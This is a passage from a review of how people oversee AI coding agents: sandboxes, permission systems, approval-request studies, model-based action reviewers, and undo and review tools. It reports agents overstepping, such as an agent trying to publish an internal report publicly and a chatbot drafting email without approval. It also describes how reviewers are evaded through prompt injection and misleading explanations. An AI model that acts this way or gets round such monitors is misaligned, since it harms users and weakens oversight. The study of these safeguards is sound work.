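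### Pi's argument against a partial sandbox

Pi's developers left out a sandbox on purpose. They argue in the security documentation that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Pi therefore runs its tools with all the permissions of the user who started it. Users who want approval requests can install an extension. The project's example, about 80 lines long, asks before running commands such as `sudo`, which runs another command with administrator rights. Users who need real isolation can add a sandbox or a small virtual machine through an extension too.

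The argument is convincing for checks that run inside the harness. Such a check has to recognise a dangerous request from its text, and a user who sees it catch one may assume it will catch them all. The argument is less convincing for a sandbox like Codex's, where the operating system applies the limits to the command and everything it starts. If the system can't enforce a policy the user has set, Codex refuses to run the command.

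Even so, the limits of Codex's sandbox support Pi's concern. It covers only commands on the user's machine, while MCP servers, app connectors and browser tools have separate controls. A user who sees that the network is off may not realise that an MCP server can still open a pull request on GitHub. Codex always asks before calling an MCP tool that the server has marked as destructive, but this relies on the server to label its tools correctly.

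One answer is to offer partial protection and describe it accurately. Docker does this in the documentation for its own agent, which calls the restricted mode "not a security boundary" and directs users to a real sandbox. Partial protection can still prevent accidents, which, unlike attacks, don't involve an attempt to get around it. If an agent misreads a path and tries to delete the wrong folder, a simple limit on writing will stop it.

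The choice then depends on what users do when the agent has no built-in sandbox. Pi's approach works well for users who set up a container, and they may get better isolation than Codex provides. But many users will just start the program in their project folder, and for them a sandbox with known gaps is safer than none.

### Research proposals and commercial agents

Coding agents are only one place where people are trying to solve this problem. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions for AI agents of any kind. They sorted the proposals by how each one handles three stages:

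| Stage | Approaches, from least to most user control |
|---|---|
| Specifying what the user wants | no choice; plain language; labels such as "private"; a fixed list of options; structured rules; any program |
| Deriving the policy that the system uses | no user input; a model predicts it; a model translates the user's words; a fixed procedure translates them; the system uses them exactly as written |
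| Enforcing the policy | no mechanism; the tool's provider checks; a model judges; a model writes checking code for each task; a model writes it once from the policy; ordinary code checks; the user decides each time |

The open coding agents fit this scheme. Gemini CLI's modes are a fixed list of options. A Codex prefix rule is a structured rule that the harness enforces as written, using ordinary code. OpenCode's "allow always" uses a fixed procedure to turn one command into a pattern. In OpenHands' basic rating, a model rates actions and the user decides only about the ones it flags.

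Michael and Roesner found three recurring aims in the 21 proposals. Twelve proposals are meant to save the user work, eleven define policies in a formal notation with an exact meaning, and twelve enforce policies without leaving the decision to a model. No proposal achieves all three. The aims conflict because policies are easiest to state in ordinary language, which is imprecise, and using a model to translate them brings back the uncertainty that formal rules should remove. Prudentia, one of the two that come closest, has exact rules and reliable enforcement but requires the user to make many decisions.

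Another weakness is that only six of the proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Six of the 21 don't define which attacks or failures they are meant to prevent, which makes it hard to judge whether they succeed. None includes a formal proof that its enforcement code is correct. Michael and Roesner think such a proof would be worth the effort because that code is a small part of an agent.

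The researchers also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. These mostly offered a choice between frequent approval requests and an automatic reviewer that the user could barely see or control. The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". In Claude Cowork, the researchers found no way in the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. Codex was clearer. Its setting for automatic review is visible and off by default, but once turned on, the review covers every tool in the session.

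The researchers could observe only how these products behaved, and that behavior may vary from day to day when a model makes the permission decisions. They also counted Codex among the closed products, although Codex CLI's source code is public. Users of the open agents can also reverse earlier approvals. Codex keeps accepted prefixes in a text file that users can edit, and OpenCode lets users remove saved approvals. In both systems, approvals that users have forgotten stay in force.

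## How people answer approval requests, and what happens when a model answers for them

An approval request protects a project only if the user's answer depends on the proposed action. In practice, users almost always say yes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

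Amazon has published figures on approval requests in Kiro, another closed-source coding agent. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report that over one week, the command-line version asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls. Users approved 97.1% of those requests. The report also found that 13.4% of sessions began with approvals turned off. At these rates, an agent that makes 200 tool calls stops about 32 times, and the user refuses about once. If each request takes 15 seconds to notice, read and answer, the user spends about eight minutes answering them.

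### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Users may be clicking through requests without reading them, or they may be reading every one and finding nearly all of them harmless. The approval rate cannot separate these. Let *u* be the share of requests that a careful reader would refuse, and *c* the share of those that the user actually catches. If users never refuse a harmless request, then

refusal rate = *u* × *c*.

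A refusal rate of 3% could mean that 3% of requests were bad and users caught them all, or that 6% were bad and users caught half. Researchers need other data to tell which, such as how long users look at a request, how often they later undo something they approved, or how they respond to a request known to be dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

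The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after answering many requests. But fatigue within the session can't explain why five out of six testers missed the command near the start. They may have brought the habit of not paying close attention from their own work, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make a model the default reviewer.

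Some requests are also hard to judge even when the user reads them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative requests to 31. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

People do much better in some conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Going by Yan's figures, people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of this overreach, slightly more than a model reviewer did. They had few requests to answer, and over a third of the actions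 were overreach, so they had more reason to stay alert than people do in ordinary coding.

Both explanations for the high approval rates are therefore probably right. Most requests are harmless, and people who see hundreds of them learn not to read them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the user's attention as limited, and argues that a system that asks five times a day may get more careful answers than one that asks 500 times. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also cites a Google DeepMind warning that attackers could wear reviewers down with requests.

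Approval rates also leave out everyone who has stopped receiving requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any command beginning with `python` or `node`, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing everything.

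### A survey of 203 developers

Developers who read code carefully do not necessarily read approval requests carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked current users of coding agents about both. They recruited participants in August and September 2026 through LinkedIn posts, referrals and Prolific, a service that supplies paid survey participants.

The researchers received 583 submissions and kept 203. They removed 122 that were incomplete or duplicated, failed an attention check, or had similar faults. They removed another 251 from people recruited through LinkedIn who had finished in under 13 minutes. Checking suspicious answers by hand eliminated seven more, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". The remaining respondents lived in 25 countries, though 64% were in the United States. Half used agents daily,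 and 79% used Claude Code.

The survey listed seven types of agent action and asked how often respondents approved each one without close review. The share who answered "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services, and 64% gave one of those answers for at least one type. That last figure was 61% among the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

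Looking at diffs was an exception, since developers who did so were less likely to let through four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to read requests less closely.

Respondents who knew of problems with agents tended to review actions less closely. Of the 147 who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. The link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many requests they approve. This does not show that hearing about an incident makes people careless. Developers who approve actions without close review may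 have more trouble with agents, and so know of more incidents.

When developers stepped in during a run, danger was not usually the reason:

| Reason for intervening | Respondents |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the user had requested | 51% |
| It was about to change files it should not touch | 35% |
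| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

They wanted the agent to check in at similar points: 65% before changes to critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% when instructions were ambiguous. Of those who had stepped in because an agent exceeded its time or budget, 63% wanted a warning about it, compared with 20% of the others. Standard approval requests rarely match these wishes, because they depend on the type of action, not on whether the agent has understood the task.

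Agents reduced the workload for 83% of respondents, but 63% found at least five of the survey's ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Of the 175 respondents who said what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, 66% mentioned reliability, and 59% wanted limits on what the agent could do, a clearer view of its actions, or a way to undo them.

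All of these results are self-reported and come from volunteers surveyed at one point in time. The 61% figure also has a low threshold, since it would include a developer who reads every request except those for internet access. Approving a familiar action without close review can be sensible. The survey did not ask about allow rules. Its strict screening may have removed some honest respondents, though the main results were in the same direction in both recruitment groups.

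### Which requests people read

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied how people decide whether to approve requests. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Some looked at only one part, such as the file name (32%) or the command or title (25%).

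Three-quarters of respondents paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% paid more attention to unexpected requests. Nearly all were more willing to allow read-only access, and 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. Around 62% said they would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never allow administrator access.

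A third admitted becoming less careful over time. Interviewees described clicking through familiar requests or giving up reviewing when a deadline was close. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a harness should not treat repeated approval as a preference, because it may just reflect tiredness. That is a good argument against learning a user's permissions automatically from past answers.

The effect of refusing a request can also be unclear. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. Codex then stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new approach still respected the refusals. The usual refuse button doesn't let users specify whether they mean "don't read this password file" or "don't do anything that needs this password."

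Like the larger survey, this study is weakened by its reliance on people's own accounts of how careful they are. Its participants came from professional contacts and online communities, which may attract people with strong opinions about agents. The share who said they read requests carefully is over three times the share of Anthropic's testers who caught the dangerous command. The groups were different, but the gap is large enough to make self-reports of careful reading hard to rely on.

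### Approving more and interrupting more

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of Claude Code based on usage records rather than self-reports. The Decoder reported that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

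Anthropic interprets the increase as people moving from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the output and intervened when needed. But the increase could have other causes. People who answer every request can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, which leave more time for something to go wrong. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusual from the start.

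Interrupting works well for the most common problem in the survey, an agent that has misunderstood the task, because the user can see the mistake as the agent works and correct it. It is much less useful when the agent runs a command that deletes a database, since the command may finish before the user reacts.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

If people rarely read approval requests, a harness can have a model answer them instead. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews some actions before they run. The user's permission rules apply first, although auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to permit almost any code. Most reading and most edits inside the project then run without review, while nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests. In the SymPy example, the edit to `kernS` would run immediately, but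 the command that runs the tests would go to the classifier unless a narrow allow rule covered it.

The classifier gets the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups, and the project's CLAUDE.md file. It doesn't get the agent's messages, so the agent's justification for a dangerous action can't affect its decision. It also doesn't get tool results, so instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page can't reach it directly. A separate check scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent.

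If the agent cancels "job abc123", a classifier that doesn't see the results can't distinguish an ID found in a search from one the agent invented. But when Anthropic included messages and results, the classifier got worse at spotting agents that exceeded their instructions. With only tool calls, it caught the most dangerous actions but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as force-pushing (overwriting a repository's shared history), deploying to production and sending sensitive data elsewhere. At Anthropic, it stopped an agent from publishing an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive had failed. When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually tries something else. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking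 the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

The classifier also responds to what users write, so "don't push" makes it block pushes that it would otherwise allow. To lift a block, users have to be specific, and "you can force-push" is not enough unless they name the branch. Anthropic warns that compacting the conversation can erase a limit like "don't push", so a deny rule is safer.

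### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the case before deciding. The filter alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage cuts this to 0.4%, but it also lets through more of the dangerous ones. The first three rows below come from the version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the last comes from the August experiment.

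| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real cases of agents going too far | missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | missed 5.7% |
| The 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers | missed 11% |

A 0.4% error rate means about one mistaken block in 250 harmless actions, and the agent usually only has to try again. The 17% figure is the most realistic measure of danger, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" has not clearly authorised a force-push.

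In the August experiment, the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked six that it had allowed. The classifier would have been a large improvement over a tester who was approving requests without reviewing them.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode and may choose manual approval for riskier work. A model also judged the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical.

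Anthropic also commissioned prompt injection tests from the evaluation company Trajectory Labs. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. However, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with the permission checks bypassed, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval requests but wants more independent confirmation. He gives the example of a package whose instructions tell the agent to download files with a particular tool before running the tests. The command looks like ordinary setup, but the tool secretly steals data.

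When auto mode appeared as a research preview, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which checked version 2.1.322 on 12 November, found that interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode. Scripted runs, and sessions in organisations using Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, still start with manual approval.

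### Codex's Guardian and Kiro's reviewer

Codex CLI has a similar feature called Auto-review, which its source code calls Guardian. It reviews actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, mostly because they have to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would have gone to the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

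The reviewer's approval rate of 99% is even higher than people's, which is another reason not to judge a reviewer by that number. In artificial tests, it refused 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes. That figure isn't directly comparable to the Claude classifier's 83%, which came from real cases. In the Trajectory Labs tests, attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review and 19% with full access. The sandbox may account for part of that difference, and OpenAI updated the reviewer after the tests.

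Unlike Claude Code's classifier, Codex's reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, and can look up missing information. This should help it determine where a job number came from, but it also exposes the reviewer to planted instructions and to the agent's explanations. Trębacz and colleagues found that attackers could sometimes mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

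Kiro introduced "Approve for me" on 10 November 2026. It applies the user's rules first and sends anything they don't cover to an Anthropic model, which can allow the action, block it, or refer it to the user when unsure. In a week of use inside Amazon, rules settled about 70% of actions. The model reviewed the rest and referred about 2% of them to the user. That is about one request per 200 actions, compared with 32 at the earlier rate. Giri and Raina give no figures for dangerous actions that the model allowed, so their results don't show how safe its decisions are.

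| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model reviews | most actions other than reading and project edits | requests to leave the sandbox, and some tool calls | actions that no rule covers |
| When it is unsure | must allow or block | must allow or block | can ask the user |
| After repeated blocks | asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in total | stops the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 | asks the user after 3 steps in a row |
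| Default | on for interactive sessions | off | off |

Of the three, only Codex has an open-source harness, so anyone can read the reviewer's instructions and see when it runs. OpenAI's *Auto-review* also explains how users can replace the policy with their own. Because a model applies the policy, a user who changes one line still has to test whether the answers change as intended. Claude Code users can print the tool's lists of rules and add to them.

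### What the user gains and gives up

A model reviewer most clearly helps people who would otherwise turn approvals off, because they gain some protection and their runs stay uninterrupted. Users who click through every request also benefit, because the classifier's accuracy in Anthropic's test stayed the same however long the session lasted. Anthropic says the change is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads each request carefully, and it advises against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure.

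The larger loss may be that users miss mistakes that aren't dangerous. Each approval request gives them a chance to see that the agent has misunderstood the task, which is the main reason developers intervene. A safety reviewer does not check for such misunderstandings. For example, if the agent changes how `kernS` handles strings in a way the user didn't want, Claude Code treats the change as an ordinary project edit and doesn't send it to the classifier. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Users who rely on it therefore have more reason to agree on a plan first. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they do read them.

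It is unclear whether people will read the few remaining requests more carefully. In Yan's study, one group set standing rules, which cut their requests from 18 to about 11. They blocked less overreach than people who were asked about every action, mostly because they approved the overreach when asked. People who seldom have to decide may also get worse at deciding. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users already have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe.

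Claude Code and Kiro both apply the user's own rules before the model's review, so users can require approval requests for a few actions that are hard to reverse, such as `git push` or publishing a release, and leave routine commands to the model. But if the agent runs a script that does the pushing, Claude Code's rule for `git push` doesn't match, and the classifier decides.

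## Following, reviewing and undoing the agent's work

After an action has run, the user can still catch a mistake by watching the agent or checking the finished work, and can fix it by undoing part of that work. All three depend on what the front end shows.

### What each view leaves out

| View | What the user can learn from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls as they run | which files and commands the agent is using | whether each call had the intended effect |
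| Diff | which lines changed | why they changed, what else depends on them, and anything the agent did outside the project |
| Test results | whether the tested behaviour works | behaviour that no test covers |
| The model's summary | the model's account of the change | anything the model overlooked or described wrongly |
| Trajectory | every message, tool call and result in order | the state of the files between steps |

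Suppose the agent stops `kernS` from crashing by catching the error and returning the user's text unprocessed. The front end shows a routine-looking edit and test run, and the diff shows a few new lines. The tests pass because none of them checks this kind of input, and the agent reports in its summary that the crash is gone. All of this is accurate, but the function now returns the wrong result. The user can discover this only by reading the function or by running the example and checking the output.

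The trajectory has the most detail, but few people will read it all. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) cites an earlier study in which the average run contained between 23,000 and 1.2 million tokens, depending on the agent. Even a complete trajectory can mislead. The paper describes a bug in RepairAgent, a research system, that kept an edit from reaching the project's files although the editing tool returned a success message. A diff taken after that step would have shown no changes.

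### What 17 developers do in practice

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. They found all four kinds of oversight described earlier, but developers put very different amounts of work into each.

To control the agent before it acted, some developers spent a lot of time configuring it, while others kept the default settings. Many put more effort into planning with the agent. They split work into small pieces that they could test separately, partly to make later review easier. One developer wrote the most important lines by hand when the agent's plan repeatedly failed to address the main issue.

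Participants rarely monitored the agent in real time. Their tasks were short, so they could wait for the result, and they noticed trouble from indirect signs such as an unusually long run. One participant found that correcting the agent partway through didn't work, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. But in the 2026 survey by Wu and colleagues, more than half of respondents said they watched the agent. Longer runs may explain part of the difference.

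Participants talked most about reviewing the agent's work after it was done, and how strictly they did so depended on the code. One developer read and approved every line of production code because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

Reviewing was hard because the developers had not written the code. One spent quite a while working out where and how to change something as small as a font size. When developers asked the agent to fix one problem, it might also change something elsewhere, so they had to review everything again.

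To save time, participants used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable description of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the summary or the list of changed functions for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Relying on tests is the most defensible of these. One participant said that if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designer wanted, nobody would need to look at the code. But writing such tests requires the same understanding of the project as reviewing the code. If the agent writes the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both the tests and the code.

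The last shortcut is riskier because it applies where the user is least able to notice a mistake. One developer released a feature in the programming language Go about a month after starting to learn it. The developer had read every line and found that they "looked legit". Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed.

Dhanorkar and colleagues think users need the shortcuts because agents produce more output than anyone can check, which seems fair. Their interviews cannot show how common each shortcut is. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most participants had generous budgets and gave their agents fairly small tasks.

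### A live map of the project

One participant asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through a large pull request before reviewing it. *Vibe-GUIDE* builds a similar idea into the interface. It displays a graph beside the chat, with up to eight boxes that each represent something the software does and labelled arrows that show how they work together. A model draws the graph from the code and updates it after each change. Boxes blink while the agent works on the matching files and stay highlighted after it finishes. The user can click a box to see details or request a change.

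In the study, 16 developers extended Python-Markdown, a library that converts formatted text into web pages. Eight of them, chosen at random, had the graph, and the other eight had only the chat. The developers had 15 minutes for each of three tasks that built on each other, then answered questions about the code with the interface still open.

| Measure (group medians) | Graph | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
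| Understanding of the features they had built, out of 16 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Minutes for task 1 | 10.1 | 9.5 |
| Minutes for task 2 | 10.3 | 14.5 |
| Minutes for task 3 | 9.6 | 11.9 |
| Mental demand, 0 to 6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Trust in the agent, 4 to 20 | 17 | 18 |

Every developer passed every test in all three tasks, yet the typical developer in either group earned little more than a third of the points for understanding the result. This is more striking than the difference between the groups, and it is a good reason not to treat passing tests as a sign that the user understands the code. The tasks made it easy to pass without understanding the code, because participants could paste the whole description into the chat and let the agent do the rest.

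To compare the groups, the researchers used Cliff's delta. It takes every possible pair of one graph user and one chat user, and subtracts the share of pairs in which the chat user scored higher from the share in which the graph user did:

δ = P(graph > chat) − P(graph < chat).

A δ of 0 means neither group tended to score higher, and 1 or −1 means one group always did. For understanding, δ was +0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to +0.53. The graph could therefore have helped or harmed understanding considerably without this study detecting it.

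The groups may have learned different things. Both earned 44 points in total, but graph users earned 37 for knowing how parts of the program relate and 7 for knowing exact locations in the code, while chat users earned 27 and 17. A developer can quickly search for a location, so the graph users' knowledge is probably more useful for review. However, the intervals for both differences include zero.

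The clearest difference was in speed. Chat users took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while graph users took 0.4 minutes longer (δ = −0.80, interval −0.95 to −0.37). Graph users may have saved time by remembering the project's structure. But the researchers examined many measures and had not planned this comparison, so the result needs a new test.

The graph's users reported slightly higher mental demand and slightly lower trust. Lower trust is not necessarily a drawback, since all eight admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. They mostly used the graph to explore, and sent 43 of their 47 requests through the chat. They still wanted diffs and tests of their own to check the work.

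### Stepping through a run and changing the past

Programmers often find bugs with a debugger, which pauses a program at chosen points so they can inspect it. Hutter and Pradel's AgentStepper applies this to agents. It can pause before and after every model response and tool call. At each pause, the user can edit what comes next, for example by correcting a command before it runs or replacing a tool's output to see how the agent reacts. AgentStepper also saves a commit in a separate history after each tool call, so the user can see what each step did to the files. Connecting it to three existing agents required changing about 40 lines of code for each.

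AgentStepper is for people who build agents, and its study tested tasks from that work. Six students and doctoral candidates used it, while another six read the ordinary log files. The two groups scored about the same on questions about what an agent had done (67% with AgentStepper and 64% with the logs). But the AgentStepper group found the bug in a faulty harness in six of ten attempts, while the log group found it in two of twelve. The AgentStepper group also reported less frustration, rating it 2.4 out of 7 compared with 5.4.

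One of the bugs was the RepairAgent fault, which is easy to spot when every step has its own diff. Hutter and Pradel report a statistically significant difference for each of the two bugs, but that seems too strong. For each bug, three of five people found it with AgentStepper and one of six found it without. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a *p*-value of 0.24, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

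A user who finds where a run went wrong may want to change something there and try again. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool built for this purpose. It saves the agents' state before each message. When the user edits an old message, AGDebugger restores the state saved before it and continues in a new branch, so the user can compare both versions.

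Its study used a team of five agents that answered questions by searching the web. Eight people had 30 minutes each to correct a failed run of 71 or 90 messages. They made 24 edits, 14 of which added more specific instructions, such as telling an agent to sort a table before reading the first row. Only two people got the agents to the right answer, both by editing a message near the start. Participants still rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5, because it helped them work out what was going wrong.

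Participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked. Because repeated runs differ even without an edit, the user would have to run both versions several times to test an edit properly.

Studies this small are good at finding problems but poor at measuring how well something works. If a problem affects a quarter of users, there is about a 90% chance (1 − 0.75⁸) that at least one of eight participants runs into it. But if two of eight participants succeed at a task, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 65%. The three studies therefore justify trying features such as a diff for every step, but they don't show that any of these interfaces makes people better at supervising a coding agent.

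### Undoing a bad edit at step 8

An undo feature can restore the files, the conversation or both. Aider uses ordinary git, the program most projects use to record their history. According to Aider's *Git integration*, Aider commits every edit it makes, and the `/undo` command reverses a change. If a file already contains the user's uncommitted work, Aider first commits that work separately, so undoing the agent's edit leaves the user's work in place.

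OpenCode saves a snapshot of each step in a hidden git store, separate from the project's own history. OpenCode's *Snapshots* explains that `/undo` takes back the whole response rather than a single step, restores the affected files and puts the user's request back in the input box for editing. `/redo` reverses the undo if the user hasn't yet sent a new request.

Suppose the user sends one message asking the agent to fix `kernS` and tidy up the functions around it. The agent fixes `kernS` at step 4 but breaks another function at step 8, and the user stops it. The table shows what each system restores. The entries for Mistral Vibe and Pi come from the source-code study by Barbaste and colleagues.

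| System | Where the user can return to | Files | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | before its latest commit | loses the bad edit, keeps the `kernS` fix | not part of the undo |
| OpenCode | before the user's message | loses both edits | returns to that point |
| Mistral Vibe | before the user's message | loses both edits, or keeps both if the user prefers | returns to that point |
| Pi | any earlier point, including just before step 8 | keeps both edits | returns to that point |

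Aider gives the best result here if the two edits came from separate rounds and the bad one came last. However, OpenOxide's *Undo and Redo*, a comparison based on an older version of the source code, found that Aider has no redo and will not undo a commit that the user has already pushed or that created a new file.

Pi stores each session as a tree, so the user can go back to any point and try a different route without losing the old one. But going back changes only the conversation. If the user goes back because an edit broke a function, the broken function is still on disk, while the model's context contains the version from before the edit. The model's next edit may fail because the text it tries to replace no longer matches the file, or it may build on code the model hasn't read. The user can avoid this by restoring the file with git or telling the model to read it again before continuing.

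Docker's agent has the opposite problem. Docker explains that `/undo` restores files but leaves the conversation unchanged. The model may therefore continue as if an edit were still in place after the user has removed it. Hermes addresses both problems with `/rollback`, which restores the files and removes the last turn of the conversation, according to Nous Research's *checkpoints and rollback*. The command also saves the current state first, so the user can reverse the rollback.

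Users may also edit files while the agent is working. By default, Hermes restores only the files it changed and keeps the user's edits. In GitHub's Copilot CLI, which is closed source, rewinding resets the entire project folder. GitHub warns that this reverts every later change, whoever made it.

In OpenCode and Mistral Vibe, the user can undo changes more precisely by asking for less in each message. If the user had requested the `kernS` fix in one message and the tidying in another, going back one message would have removed only the bad edit. Committing each good result also lets the user discard a later bad edit without losing earlier work, and it works in any harness, even one without an undo feature.

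### What undo cannot reach

OpenCode's snapshots leave out files that git ignores, files over 2 MiB that git isn't tracking, and anything outside the session's folder. Ignored files often include installed packages, local databases and files with passwords. If the agent overwrites a file that the snapshot left out, `/undo` won't restore it. OpenCode's documentation recommends keeping commits or backups of anything important.

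Some effects are beyond the reach of any of these systems:

- **A pushed commit.** The user can push another commit that reverses it, but other people may already have copied the first. If it contained a password, the user has to change the password.
- **A sent request.** An email, a payment or a comment on a public issue has already reached someone else. Epperson and colleagues give email as their example of an action that AGDebugger cannot reset.
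- **A changed database.** Restoring the project's code does not restore records that the code deleted. That requires a backup of the database itself.

For these actions, a check beforehand, such as a rule that requires the user's approval before every `git push`, is far more useful than a review afterwards. During development, an agent can also work with a copy of the database, so that recovering from a mistake only means making another copy.

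### Whether people should still review code

In most software teams, a second person reviews a change before it becomes part of the project. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents should take over most of this work. The paper combines earlier research into three claims and contains no new experiment.

Monperrus first argues that agents can meet all the goals of code review more cheaply. He lists the goals as finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. He cites research in which human reviewers mostly commented on style and small improvements and rarely caught deep errors in logic. An agent can read the whole file, its history and the tests, then fix what it finds.

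He also argues that having agents write code and people review it cannot last, because agents produce more changes than people can read, so reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. He adds that developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their time on reviews, and that those who submit changes often wait more than a day for a response. As agents find more of the defects, a human reviewer has fewer left to catch but takes just as long.

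Despite its title, the paper proposes keeping some human review. An independent agent would check most changes. People would review the changes it flags as uncertain, along with high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible.

The paper answers five objections:

| Objection | Monperrus's answer |
|---|---|
| Agents miss defects and may approve them without any sign of doubt | use several different agents, require them to agree, and train them to admit uncertainty |
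| A model may overlook the same security flaws it tends to write | use models that specialise in security |
| An attacker can hide instructions to the reviewer in the code | treat this as a major threat, since no complete defence exists |
| Only people can judge whether a change fits the system's design | use design documents and separate architecture reviews |
| A person must be accountable for ethical and legal harm | deal with ethics when setting requirements and monitoring the software, and refer risky changes to people |

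How much several reviewers help depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each of two agents misses a share *m* of defects, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, both miss

*m*² + *ρ* · *m*(1 − *m*).

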